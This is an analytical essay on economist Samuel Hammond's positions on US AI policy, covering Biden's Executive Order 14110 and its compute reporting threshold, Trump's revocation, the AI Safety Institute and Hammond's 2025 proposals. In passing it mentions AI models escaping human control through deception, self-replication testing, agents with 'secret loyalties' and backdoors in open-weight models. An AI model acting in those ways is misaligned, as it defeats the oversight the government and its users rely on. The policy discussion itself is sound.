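# Samuel Hammond on US executive action on AI, from Biden's 2023 order to Trump's 2025 plan

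## Who Samuel Hammond is and what he wants from government

Samuel Hammond is an economist who directs artificial intelligence (AI) policy at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-of-centre technology think tank in Washington. Since 2023 he has testified, filed comments and written essays on how the US government should handle advanced AI. Much of that work concerns President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 (the Biden order), President Donald Trump's revocation of it in January 2025, the government's AI Safety Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. Hammond favours close government oversight of the companies building the most powerful systems and much lighter regulation of almost everything else.

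He came to AI from social policy. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) profile *Samuel Hammond* (2026) lists earlier posts as an economist specialising in regional development for the Government of Canada and as a graduate research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. He then directed social policy at the Niskanen Center, another Washington think tank, where he remains a senior fellow. The Mercatus podcast episode *Sam Hammond on Welfare Reform and Social Insurance* is representative of his work in those years. When he recorded *AI Revolution*, a three-hour interview for the podcast From the New World, he was still at Niskanen but was also writing about AI in his newsletter, Second Best. FAI started its AI programme in April 2023, and Hammond was a senior economist there by that summer. He is now its chief economist and head of AI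 policy.

Hammond says he used to be a "hardcore libertarian". He said on the Center for Humane Technology's 2025 podcast *The Narrow Path* that reading history changed his mind. He came to see property rights, the rule of law and religious freedom as recent constructions that in some cases grew out of stronger states, which new technologies such as the printing press had helped to build. He concluded that large changes in technology bring similarly large changes in institutions, and he expects AI to bring the next such change in institutions much faster.

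### What a president can do alone

An executive order is a written directive from the president. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, a primer from the research service that advises Congress, that an order has the force of law only when it rests on a power the president already holds. That power can come from Article II of the Constitution or from a statute in which Congress delegated authority. Within those limits, a president can redirect federal agencies without a vote in Congress. Biden's order also applied to private companies through the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry and demand information from it for national defence. A president cannot use an order to spend money that Congress has not appropriated, and courts can review whether the president had the power to issue it.

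A president can cancel a predecessor's executive orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) gives an example involving four presidents. In April 1992 George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell their employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed the order in February 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton in February 2001, and Barack Obama reversed Bush in January 2009. A policy lasts longer if Congress writes it into law, which it never did for the Biden order.

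The main federal steps since 2023 were these:

- 30 October 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* records in its notes to the US Code.
- November 2023: The Commerce Department sets up AISI inside its standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).
- 20 January 2025: Trump revokes the Biden order on his first day back in office.
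- June 2025: The Commerce Department renames AISI the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and changes its remit.
- 23 July 2025: The White House publishes the AI Action Plan.
- December 2025: Trump signs an order against a patchwork of state AI laws, according to the White House's fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).
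- 2 June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, whose text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026); it asks agencies to design a voluntary scheme for early government access to the strongest models.
- August 2026: The White House completes that scheme but does not publish it, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).
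- 29 September 2026: Trump signs the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order on what the government calls AI.
- October 2026: Trump picks Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

### Watching the few companies that build AGI

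Hammond's reactions to these events rest on three premises. The one that sets him apart from many opponents of regulation is that a person can be ambivalent about most AI regulation and still favour oversight of the frontier labs. These are the handful of companies that train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. He makes this point in *Ninety-five theses on AI*, a list of short claims from 2024 hosted on the Foundation for American Innovation's website.

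He had already argued for such oversight before the Biden order. In July 2023 he sent a comment, *Developing a National AI Strategy* (Hammond, 2023), to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was collecting public advice on the subject. His premise was that the right strategy depends on how soon artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds human experts at nearly any task. He wrote that people who think AGI is distant will worry mostly about algorithmic bias and discrimination, but that if it is near, those concerns "pale in comparison" with preparing for it. He leaned towards thinking it was near, and cited a median forecast of 2032 from the prediction site Metaculus for a demanding version of AGI that includes robotics.

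The practical argument was that if training costs kept climbing, only a few firms could stay at the frontier, and a regulator could keep track of them. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had cost about $4.6 million, while estimates for GPT-4 exceeded $100 million. A pitch deck from the AI company Anthropic projected $1 billion for a model ten times as powerful as GPT-4. As a simple way to identify which models the regulator should look at, Hammond proposed training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a computer performs while training a model. Google's PaLM, the largest model of 2022, took 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and credible estimates put GPT-4 at around 10^25. A threshold of 10^26 would therefore be about ten times the compute used to train the strongest model then available, and would cover the next generation of models but not existing ones.

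Companies planning a training run above that line would have to register it in advance with a coordinating agency, which would oversee outside safety audits and evaluations. The agency could change the threshold over time and add criteria for risks that compute doesn't measure well, such as those from models with biological uses. Hammond suggested that the agency might go further by auditing the companies' security, requiring them to move sensitive research into secured facilities, or compelling rivals to share safety information that competition law would otherwise stop them from sharing. He thought that if AGI came within reach, it might become prudent for the leading programmes to merge into a joint venture modelled on the Manhattan Project or the physics laboratory CERN.

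Less than four months later, the Biden order used the same figure, 10^26 FLOP, to decide which developers had to report to the government. The White House may not have taken the number from Hammond, because similar ideas were circulating in July. In his December 2023 testimony to a House subcommittee, *White House Policy on AI*, Hammond (2023) cited *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper that Markus Anderljung and colleagues had published two days before his July comment. He also testified that the threshold was roughly two orders of magnitude above GPT-4's training compute, whereas the estimates in his comment imply one. The difference matters a little because it changes how soon companies would start to cross the threshold.

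The scheme depends on dangerous abilities remaining expensive to develop. If a cheap model acquired them, a rule based on compute would miss it, and the few companies that regulators could feasibly oversee would no longer be the right ones to watch. Hammond saw this in 2023, so the agency he proposed could add other criteria, though these would be harder to write and enforce than a single compute threshold.

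He has also insisted throughout that the law should not lump these systems together with ordinary software. His 2023 comment asked for a legal definition separating general systems from "narrow AI", in which he included plain rules-based automation. In September 2026, Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" everywhere, as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, and a day later NIST's general page on AI carried the title "Super intelligence". FAI followed in November by renaming its own programme Super Intelligence Policy. In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, Hammond adopted the new term but used it more narrowly than the order had, reserving it for persistent, goal-directed agents that outdo human experts in several respects. He advised this and future administrations not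 to apply it to just any algorithm.

### Narrow rules for AI and fewer rules elsewhere

Hammond is sceptical of most other AI legislation. In Part II of the theses, he argues that a comprehensive statute is unwise at a technological turning point because the categories it would have to name are still shifting. Regulations suit the industry that existed when officials wrote them, and they become outdated when it changes fast. He would rather leave policymakers room for discretion, and he wants states to modernise their own services and avoid a patchwork of incompatible safety rules.

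Hammond thinks the main barriers to using AI are laws that have nothing to do with AI. On the Center for Humane Technology podcast, recorded while Congress was debating a ban on state AI rules, he said the proposal rested on a faulty assumption about what slows AI down. His example was the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines after three phases of human trials. Computer models of the body might one day predict a drug's effects without such trials. But the trial process is set by law, so the FDA could not just accept the predictions, and medical progress would depend on how quickly Congress acted.

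Hammond also argues in the theses that AI will make existing laws stricter in effect unless governments loosen them as monitoring gets cheaper. Legislators write rules expecting officials to catch only some of the people who break them. If a town's police stop one speeding driver in a thousand, and software then makes it possible to detect and fine every one, the speed limit becomes far stricter even though its wording hasn't changed.

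His remedy combines "targeted regulation with comprehensive deregulation across most sectors". On the podcast he said that, given a magic wand, he would impose more rigorous oversight and safety standards on the AGI labs while declaring a "jubilee" on existing regulations in most other fields. Daniel Barcay, a co-host, objected that letting change run through an agency like the FDA sounded like the utopian movements that, according to Hammond's own theses, usually end badly. Hammond replied that utopians believe they know how things will turn out, and he does not. He wants experiments and quick feedback. His reply addresses the charge of utopianism but leaves open which protections for patients or borrowers should be removed first, and who would bear the losses from a failed experiment.

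If Congress holds off on comprehensive AI law and officials keep their discretion, as Hammond wants, oversight of the labs is likely to rest on executive orders, which a new president can quickly cancel. His positions on oversight and legislation are still compatible, because a short statute covering only the largest developers would not be the comprehensive kind he warns against. The agency in his 2023 comment, with authority to override other law, would probably have needed a statute.

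### A government that keeps up

In Part VII of the theses, Hammond writes that government bureaucracies are highly exposed to disruption by AI and will need "firmware-level" reform of the civil service, procurement, administrative procedure and the structure of agencies. He warns that extra layers of process around the government's own use of AI raise the risk of "systemic government failure", because the public sector is losing what he calls an arms race with the private sector to adopt AI.

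His clearest example, from the December 2023 testimony, involves the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. The effort of drafting requests and appealing refusals now limits the number of both. Hammond expected AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, to automate both steps. Suppose an office receives 1,000 requests a month and can answer all of them. If agents raise the number to 5,000 and the office still answers 1,000, the backlog grows by 4,000 a month. After a year it reaches 48,000, or four years of work at the same pace. Hammond compared the result to a denial-of-service attack, in which hackers disable a website by flooding it with traffic, although every FOIA request could be legitimate.

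He wanted agencies to respond with AI that finds, reviews and releases the records. If that software let the office handle 5,000 requests a month, the backlog would stop growing and the government would be more open than before. Hammond says less about the alternative, reducing demand through higher fees or limits on each requester. That would be quicker and need no new technology, but it would take away some of the access the law exists to provide.

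The same mismatch could appear wherever the public deals with government. Cheap AI lawyers could overwhelm the courts. The FDA typically approves around 50 new drug molecules a year, and Hammond doubted that it could manage 500, let alone 50,000, under its present procedures. He also pointed to work that agencies could speed up immediately. The Federal Trade Commission had about 30 attorneys policing competition in the whole health care industry, and they read tens of thousands of subpoenaed emails by hand. A language model could pick out the most suspicious messages for an attorney to check. He told the podcast's hosts that private services may displace agencies that fail to adapt, much as Uber displaced licensed taxis.

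Hammond wants officials to adopt new technology gradually. On the podcast he recommended letting government staff experiment freely and writing procedures only after useful habits had formed. He also warned that a government that commits to a technology a few years too early can get stuck with an inferior version, and noted that Washington has usually been a "fast follower" of business. By November 2026 he was also warning that untested agents on government systems might have "secret loyalties" to someone other than the government. An agency that takes this risk seriously has to test its AI before relying on it, which takes time and adds some of the process that he wanted to remove in his theses.

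## Biden's order: support for reporting, doubts about the rest

Executive Order 14110 runs to almost 20,000 words, most of them instructions to federal agencies. Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the pro-technology nonprofit Abundance Institute, wanted Congress to rein it in. In *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he counted 136 reports, rules and other deliverables, and found only two longer executive orders in US history. Hammond liked more of the order than Chilson did, including its easier visas for AI experts and its push to hire them into government. He most strongly supported section 4.2, which required developers of the largest models to report to the government. He was much less sure about the many pages on how agencies should use AI themselves.

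### What section 4.2 required

In section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110* (2023), Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public safety. Its examples were helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses.

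Companies had to tell the government about:

- their current and planned training runs, and how they protected them from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the finished model's parameters, and how they kept them secure
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm, and what the company had done about the problems

NIST was supposed to write guidance for the red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on a few dangers, such as biological weapons and self-replication. Hammond told Congress that the order required the largest developers to adopt red-teaming, but under the interim wording they only had to disclose what they had done. Section 4.2 of the order did not require a licence or let officials stop a training run.

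Until Commerce wrote its own technical criteria, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (FLOP). The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the word fragments a model learns from. A model with 10^12 parameters trained on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens would need about 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the general threshold. With 1.7 × 10^13 tokens, it would need 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP, and its developer would have to report. A biology model with 10^10 parameters would cross the lower threshold at about 1.7 × 10^12 tokens.

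The order also required owners of very large computing clusters to report the clusters' location and computing power. The threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that rate would take about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations.

Biden based all these duties on the Defense Production Act (DPA). For cloud computing, he relied on separate emergency powers against foreign cyberattacks. Commerce was to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could help with such attacks. A related rule would require foreign resellers of US cloud services to check their foreign customers' identities.

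### Why Hammond wanted a compute threshold

Hammond's first public reaction was a post saying he was "pleasantly surprised" to see a compute threshold in the order. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz included it in *Reactions to the Executive Order*, a compilation from the days after Biden signed the order. Hammond expected many people to object that government should regulate only the uses of AI. He answered that no one can predict which abilities will emerge in a highly general system, so regulators cannot list its dangerous uses in advance.

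Five weeks later he took the same position before a House Oversight subcommittee. In *Written Testimony of Samuel Hammond* (2023), he said he was "particularly impressed" by the focus on dual-use models, because the order defined them narrowly. At the hearing, Representative Eric Burlison said the government should stay out of such a new industry. Hammond agreed about software in general. He said the United States led in AI partly because nobody needs permission to launch an app, and he expected companies to deal with deepfakes themselves. But he called the dual-use rules "a reasonable exception".

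Several AI developers wanted the reverse. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine learning researcher, wrote that regulation should apply at the application layer, meaning products built on top of models. Jim Fan of the chipmaker Nvidia gave the example of someone mounting a gun on a robot dog and guiding it with image-recognition software of under 100 million parameters, which no compute threshold would catch.

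Hammond answers the general argument in his 2024 theses, on the Foundation for American Innovation website. He argues that rules based on "use" or "risk" sound friendlier to markets but often cover far more of the economy, citing the European Union's AI Act. A compute threshold involves a few laboratories, whereas a use-based rule can reach every hospital or bank that adopts a chatbot. The Act is a less clear example than he suggests, because it has a compute threshold too. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), that threshold starts at 10^25 FLOP and brings heavier duties, including risk assessments and incident reports. Hammond does not specifically address Fan's robot. In the theses, he leaves lesser risks to defensive technology and to institutions adapting, and the only such risk he names is deepfakes.

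Hammond accepted that compute is an imperfect measure. He testified that dangerous abilities "do not necessarily correlate" with the amount of compute used in training, and noted that Commerce could revise the criteria for that reason. But he valued the measure's simplicity and considered compute a reliable guide to the performance of general models, citing a 2023 analysis by David Owen of the research group Epoch AI. The theses describe the threshold as "a temporary measure".

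*Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) is harsher, calling 10^26 arbitrary and citing Pixelfly, a training technique that maintains image-recognition performance with much less compute. Pixelfly is weak evidence about frontier models, which are far larger and do many more things. Models such as OpenAI's o1 raise a more serious problem, because they do better on hard questions by computing for longer before they answer. For this reason, Epoch AI does not estimate their training compute from their test scores. Two models with the same training compute can now differ considerably in capability, but section 4.2 would have treated them alike. Hammond later moved to thresholds based on capabilities.

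In *I Got 95 Theses But a Glitch Ain't One*, Mowshowitz agreed with all eight of Hammond's theses on oversight of the labs. He thought that when compute is a poor measure of a model's capability, the result is a false alarm, as when a company uses a lot of compute badly and gets a poor model. That overlooks the opposite error, in which a dangerous model is trained with too little compute to reach the reporting threshold.

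### How far away the threshold was

Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold was only about five times higher. That gap is smaller than the tenfold one implied by Hammond's July comment and the hundredfold one in his testimony.

Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, developers would close a fivefold gap in compute in one year and a hundredfold gap in nearly three.

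These are Epoch AI's estimates for five well-known models:

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the 10^26 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative) | 1.5 |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 4.6 |
| Grok 4 | about 5 × 10^26 | 5 |

Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, was the first model to pass the reporting threshold, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Hammond was right when he testified fourteen months earlier that no company was likely to deploy such a model for "a year or more". His October post, based on a Metaculus forecast, had suggested that the threshold might not matter until after 2025, which was too late. Trump revoked the order a month before Grok-3 came out. But the reporting duty also covered planned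 training, so a company preparing a run of this size would have had to report it well before release.

The table relies on outside estimates because most developers do not publish their training compute. With the reporting requirements in force, the government would have had the companies' own figures.

### Would reporting protect the big companies?

Hammond put the most effort into answering the objection that the order was regulatory capture, in which established companies use rules to keep out competitors. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, called the order "a clear case of regulatory capture" in *Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk*. *Trump's Big, Bold AI Gamble* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, made the same charge and called the order "one-size-fits-all". The investor Marc Andreessen also criticised the threshold,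 and said on a podcast that onerous rules would hold Americans back while China moved ahead, as Fortune reported in July 2024.

Hammond replies to the objection about costs in his eighth thesis, where he writes that safety testing and disclosure for training runs of $100 million or more are neither regulatory capture nor a meaningful barrier to entry "relative to the cost of compute". The figures in 2023 supported this. If GPT-4 cost $100 million, a run at the order's threshold would have cost nearly $500 million at the same price per operation. A company spending that much can afford to write a report, and a start-up training below the threshold had nothing to file. Section 4.2 exempted nearly every AI developer in the country, so "one-size-fits-all" is also an odd description of it.

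Lebron (2023), in *Agustin Lebron on the new AI Executive Order (from my email)*, even expected the threshold to help OpenAI's competitors, because a company able to build a system just below it would have a more level playing field. He also thought the rule would encourage research into getting more from less training data. His forecast applies better to a limit on compute than to a duty to register, which gives the largest developers little reason to slow down.

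Ng's version of the objection was that small companies without compliance departments would eventually reach the threshold, because "today's supercomputer is tomorrow's pocket watch". He also expected the reports to become more burdensome. Forecasts support his first point. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates that between 45 and 148 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, up from two in April 2025. Epoch AI's central projection is over 200 notable models above that level by the start of 2030.

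Hammond's argument depends on someone raising the threshold, as Commerce could have done. His thesis refers to training runs costing $100 million, but the order set the threshold as a number of operations, and operations get cheaper every year. Mowshowitz saw a problem with raising it, because better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same compute. Safety might therefore require a lower threshold even as fairness to small companies required a higher one. He thought the paperwork for harmless models could stay trivial, perhaps a few lines giving the compute, the data centre and the tests the company had run.

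The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) proposed making section 4.2 a permanent Commerce Department regulation. According to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, developers would report every quarter on their plans for the next six months, and then answer follow-up questions. The proposal kept the reporting threshold for models at 10^26 FLOP and raised the networking speed at which a cluster had to be reported from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. Eleven months after the order, Commerce had not tried to extend the duty to smaller models, but that was too short a time to test Ng's prediction about growing burdens.

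### Was the Defense Production Act the right law?

Hammond testified that using the DPA "may be controversial" but was warranted insofar as the models posed real risks to national security. In his theses, he adds that people who doubt AGI is near should still consider its use prudent. If nobody knows when dangerous abilities will arrive, a duty to disclose keeps the government's options open with little burden. He also mentions the "unique affordances" of the Department of Defense, although the order had Commerce collect the reports and gave Defense only a consulting role.

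Chilson told the same subcommittee in March 2024 that the Defense Production Act did not allow the reporting requirement. Congress passed the law during the Korean War to help the government get the goods it needed for defence. Presidents normally use it to give government contracts priority or to pay for more factory capacity. Section 4.2 did neither, and it required confidential documents from companies that might have no government contract. Chilson also saw no emergency, since the order itself described AI as advancing rapidly, and he objected that the "ongoing" duties had no end date. He thought the most relevant provision was section 705, which officials mostly use to survey industries before deciding where to expand production.

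The Commerce proposal took that approach by amending the department's existing industrial survey rules. This gave the reporting requirements a stronger legal basis than the order's general reference to the DPA, but did not settle whether a survey power covers regular reports on safety tests.

Hammond explains why the government should have the information, but that doesn't settle Chilson's legal question of whether Congress ever gave the president the power to demand it. Chilson says the DPA is for shortages of supplies, and a risk to national security can be real without being a shortage. Mowshowitz was franker about why the order used the DPA, calling it the only mechanism available to the president while Congress was incapable of legislating. He said he would have preferred a new law.

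Hammond wanted Congress to monitor the reporting requirements to make sure that they stayed within the law and did not become cumbersome. He warned of "mission creep" when discussing the cloud rules, which he called an early form of "KYC for compute". KYC, or "know your customer", is the duty of banks to check who their clients are. He assured the subcommittee that the cloud requirements applied only to training runs above the threshold or to dual-use models. That was true of the reports on training runs, but the identity checks by foreign resellers covered any foreign person who opened an account, however little computing they bought.

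Hammond's concern about China gave him his own reason for wanting to know who was using American cloud services. When the subcommittee's chair, Nancy Mace, asked the witnesses what kept them up at night, he said that China could win the race to AGI, and that it could use advanced chips through cloud services in Singapore and elsewhere. He wanted that loophole closed. The proposed reports could have shown the government who was using the loophole, but would not have stopped them.

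### The government's own use of AI

Chilson thought the order was strongest where it told agencies how to manage their own AI. Hammond had more doubts about this part than about section 4.2. At the hearing he said he worried that the order did not go far enough and "could even hinder" the government's adoption of AI by focusing too much on hypothetical harms. He still said yes when Representative Gerald Connolly asked whether it was a good start.

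The order required each agency to appoint a chief AI officer and set up an AI governance board. Hammond thought a board might speed things up by coordinating an agency's efforts, or might spend its time "policing the phantom risks posed by basic machine learning". AI is now part of so much software that a board with authority over AI could end up reviewing ordinary computer systems. The order's definition of AI made this more likely. Chilson, citing Sinofsky, said it probably covered financial software from the 1980s.

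To avoid slow and duplicated approvals, Hammond proposed copying FedRAMP, the federal programme that checks the security of cloud services. If twenty agencies want the same chatbot, one government-wide review could replace twenty. The chief AI officers could then focus on systems built for particular agencies. He also wanted Congress to pay for modernisation and to order a survey of which federal jobs AI could automate or assist.

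The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, published a draft of the detailed rules for agencies two days after the order. Under a 2020 law, such guidance was due more than two years earlier, and Hammond cited the delay as evidence of how slowly government moves. Two other witnesses shared some of his concerns about the draft. Ross Nodurft of the Alliance for Digital Innovation feared that vague definitions would make officials avoid AI. Kate Goodloe of BSA, which represents software companies, praised OMB's approach but said two agencies could reach opposite conclusions about whether the same system affected people's rights or safety.

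Rumman Chowdhury, who runs a nonprofit that tests AI systems, disagreed that the harms were hypothetical. She told the subcommittee about an algorithm for allocating kidneys that had discriminated against Black patients. Representative Summer Lee described a child protection agency in her Pennsylvania district whose risk-scoring tool, according to an Associated Press investigation, might be biased against people with disabilities. Tools like these can be fairly basic machine learning, the kind Hammond did not want boards to spend time on, and someone could miss a transplant or lose custody of a child because of a mistake. His FedRAMP proposal doesn't deal with this, because a security review of a product cannot show whether one agency's use of it is fair.

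Hammond's examples of the harm done by delay involved old computers. He told Mace that people had queued around the block for unemployment benefits during the pandemic partly because state systems ran on mainframe technology 50 or 60 years old. Those systems were out of date long before anyone proposed a governance board, so they are a good reason to spend money on modernisation but little evidence about whether Biden's safeguards would slow it down.

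In December 2023 Hammond said it was difficult to judge in the abstract whether the new framework would speed up or slow down adoption. By 2024 he had become more critical. When he warns in the theses about extra layers of process, he names "Biden's OMB directive" as the example, but he gives no case of an agency that it had held back. Mowshowitz agreed with Hammond about the labs but disagreed with him on this point. He accepted that delays over minor concerns do some harm, but thought the government was certain to fail if it adopted AI with no such policies. He added that this was not a strong area for him.

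## After the revocation: the lost reporting duty and the AI Safety Institute

Before the 2024 election, Hammond wrote an essay arguing that effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, had reason to prefer Trump to Kamala Harris. Part of his case was that the next president might be in office when AGI arrived. The risks of AGI were still mostly theoretical, he reasoned, so the Republicans, whom he saw as a party driven by ideas, would handle them better than a coalition of interest groups such as teachers' unions. His evidence was that the first Trump administration had launched Operation Warp Speed, its programme to speed up Covid vaccines, without any lobby asking for it.

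Hammond had also sat on the AI policy committee of Project 2025, an agenda led by the conservative Heritage Foundation think tank. The Trump campaign did not officially endorse the agenda. In TIME's *What Donald Trump’s Win Means For AI*, published after the election in November 2024, Hammond said the people advising the project had a "very clear focus" on AGI and catastrophic risks.

Hammond told TIME that it would not surprise him if a Trump order kept or even expanded the core national security provisions of the Biden order. He also said that "most Republicans are supportive of the AISI" and that only fringe voices would try to close it. Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute was more pessimistic. He told TIME that the AISI was "almost certainly" viewed as an inhibitor to innovation, which did not fit Trump's apparent agenda.

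### What the revocation ended

When Trump revoked the Biden order on 20 January 2025, he made no exception for section 4.2. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule the previous September but never finalised it, so no regulation kept the reporting duty in force. On the same day, Trump froze new regulations across the government. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI, What’s Affected, and What Comes Next?*, the freeze also halted the proposed rule on foreign customers who train large models through US cloud providers.

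Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It directed officials to review what agencies had done under the Biden order and to suspend or revoke anything that conflicted with the new policy. It also gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise its rules on agencies' own use of AI, which Hammond had criticised. The order called for an AI Action Plan but did not replace the reporting duty.

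The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* plays down the effect of the repeal because agencies had already finished nearly all the tasks Biden gave them. That is true of one-off work such as reports and guidance, but Section 4.2 was meant to bring in new information with each large training run.

AISI survived because it did not depend on the Biden order. The Commerce Department created it under powers the department already had, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that had campaigned for AISI. Many people connect the institute with the order because the government announced it a day after Biden signed. Trump's new order did not mention AISI, so its future depended on Howard Lutnick, the incoming commerce secretary, and on whether the White House took an interest.

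AISI nearly lost most of its staff a month later. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, described reports that the administration was about to fire up to 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. The cuts would fall on probationary employees, usually those in their first year in a job, because they are easier to dismiss. AISI was so new that most of its staff were still on probation. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, had announced her departure two weeks earlier, and NIST had no permanent director either.

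The administration did not carry out the threat against AISI. In Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*, the policy writer Dean Ball argued for keeping AISI and giving it more money. He blamed some of the hostility on the Biden administration, which had used "AI safety" to cover everything from biased algorithms to catastrophe. Many people in Washington thought AISI was trying to make AI "woke", but Ball knew of nothing it had published that fitted the description.

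### How the forecasts turned out

Hammond's prediction about the security provisions was tentative, worded as "would not surprise me," and it was half right at best. Trump dropped compulsory reporting, the part of the Biden order that Hammond supported most strongly. AISI continued testing for cyber and biological risks, and this became more central to its work, although companies still took part voluntarily.

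Hammond's claim about Republican support for AISI held up better. Lawmakers from both parties had sponsored bills to establish it in law, and in June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced one by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). McBride was partly right about the administration, which removed "safety" from the office's name and later gave it only a minor role in important decisions. But Hammond's claim was about Republicans in general, and support in Congress did not give AISI much influence in the White House.

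His account of Project 2025 is harder to assess, because outsiders could not check what the committee had discussed. Whatever its members believed, Trump's first AI orders showed little sign of it. The January order focused more on keeping AI "free from ideological bias" than on AGI.

Three months into Trump's term, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Three Months In, Evaluating Three Rationalist Cases for Trump*, compared Hammond's essay with events. Hammond had written that AI safety was not a partisan issue and linked to a poll in which 69% of voters, including 64% of Republicans, supported the Biden order. Trump revoked the order anyway. The reviewer thought Hammond's arguments were not very specific, but acknowledged that he got the focus on China he wanted. The reviewer also thought all three writers had paid too much attention to the Republican Party's history and too little to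 Trump himself. This is a fair criticism of Hammond, who had inferred what Trump would do from the economists behind Warp Speed and the advisers on Project 2025.

Hammond conceded that "we've been mostly sampling from the left tail", meaning events so far had come from the bad end of the range he expected. His official position was still "too soon to tell". That was reasonable for his larger claim about which party would handle AGI better, but not for the reporting duty, which had already been lost.

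### What he asked for in March 2025

On 14 March 2025, Hammond tried to get the reporting duty restored in his response to the government's request for ideas for the AI Action Plan. The frontier security section of the Foundation for American Innovation's *Developing an AI Action Plan* (2025) begins with recent reports from OpenAI and Anthropic that their best models were close to being able to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Hammond expected these abilities to spread to open-weight models, which anyone can run and modify, as computing got cheaper. Monitoring the frontier could therefore give officials early warning of what would eventually be available to everyone. He was also assuming a shorter timeline than in 2023, citing forecasts of a weaker form of AGI as early as 2026.

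He asked the administration to reinstate a modified section 4.2 and to set up an AI Operations Center. A senior member of the National Security Council staff would coordinate its creation. The center would monitor AI developments around the clock and assess risks in real time with the Defense Department, Homeland Security, the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

The centre would get information from companies under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, the survey power that Chilson had considered the most relevant provision. Collecting constant updates from a few companies would stretch that power further than the quarterly reports Commerce had proposed.

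Hammond wanted to keep AISI, with its voluntary standards and its tests for national security risks, and to require it to test foreign open-weight models such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. He also wanted it to promote American exports, in a policy he called "Open Source Diplomacy". AISI would inspect the training code and data of American open-weight models for backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input can trigger). If it found none, it could vouch for a model's use in critical infrastructure, which would give foreign buyers a reason to choose that model over a Chinese one. The 280 members of AISI's consortium of companies, universities and other groups would act as "de facto embassies" for systems built to American standards.

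This would give AISI a conflict of interest. If it found a serious flaw in an American model, publishing the finding could damage the exports it was supposed to promote. Its approval would be valuable only if buyers believed it would sometimes withhold it, and Hammond does not explain how to protect AISI's independence.

### How a capability threshold would work

Hammond's largest proposed change to section 4.2 was to decide which models it covered by what they can do, instead of by the Biden order's compute threshold. AISI and the national laboratories would work with industry on benchmarks, standardised tests that measure how much a model could help someone make a weapon. The government would publish a running record of the best scores by open and closed models. Hammond suggested that a developer might have to disclose information only if its model "significantly" advanced the state of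 the art.

Suppose the best existing model scores 60 on a chemistry benchmark, and the rule counts a gain of five points as significant. A developer then has to report a model only if it scores at least 65, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. This deals with two weaknesses of the compute threshold, which misses dangerous models trained with little compute and catches harmless ones trained with a lot. It also suits reasoning models such as o1, whose rise Hammond mentioned elsewhere in the filing, in his advice on chip exports.

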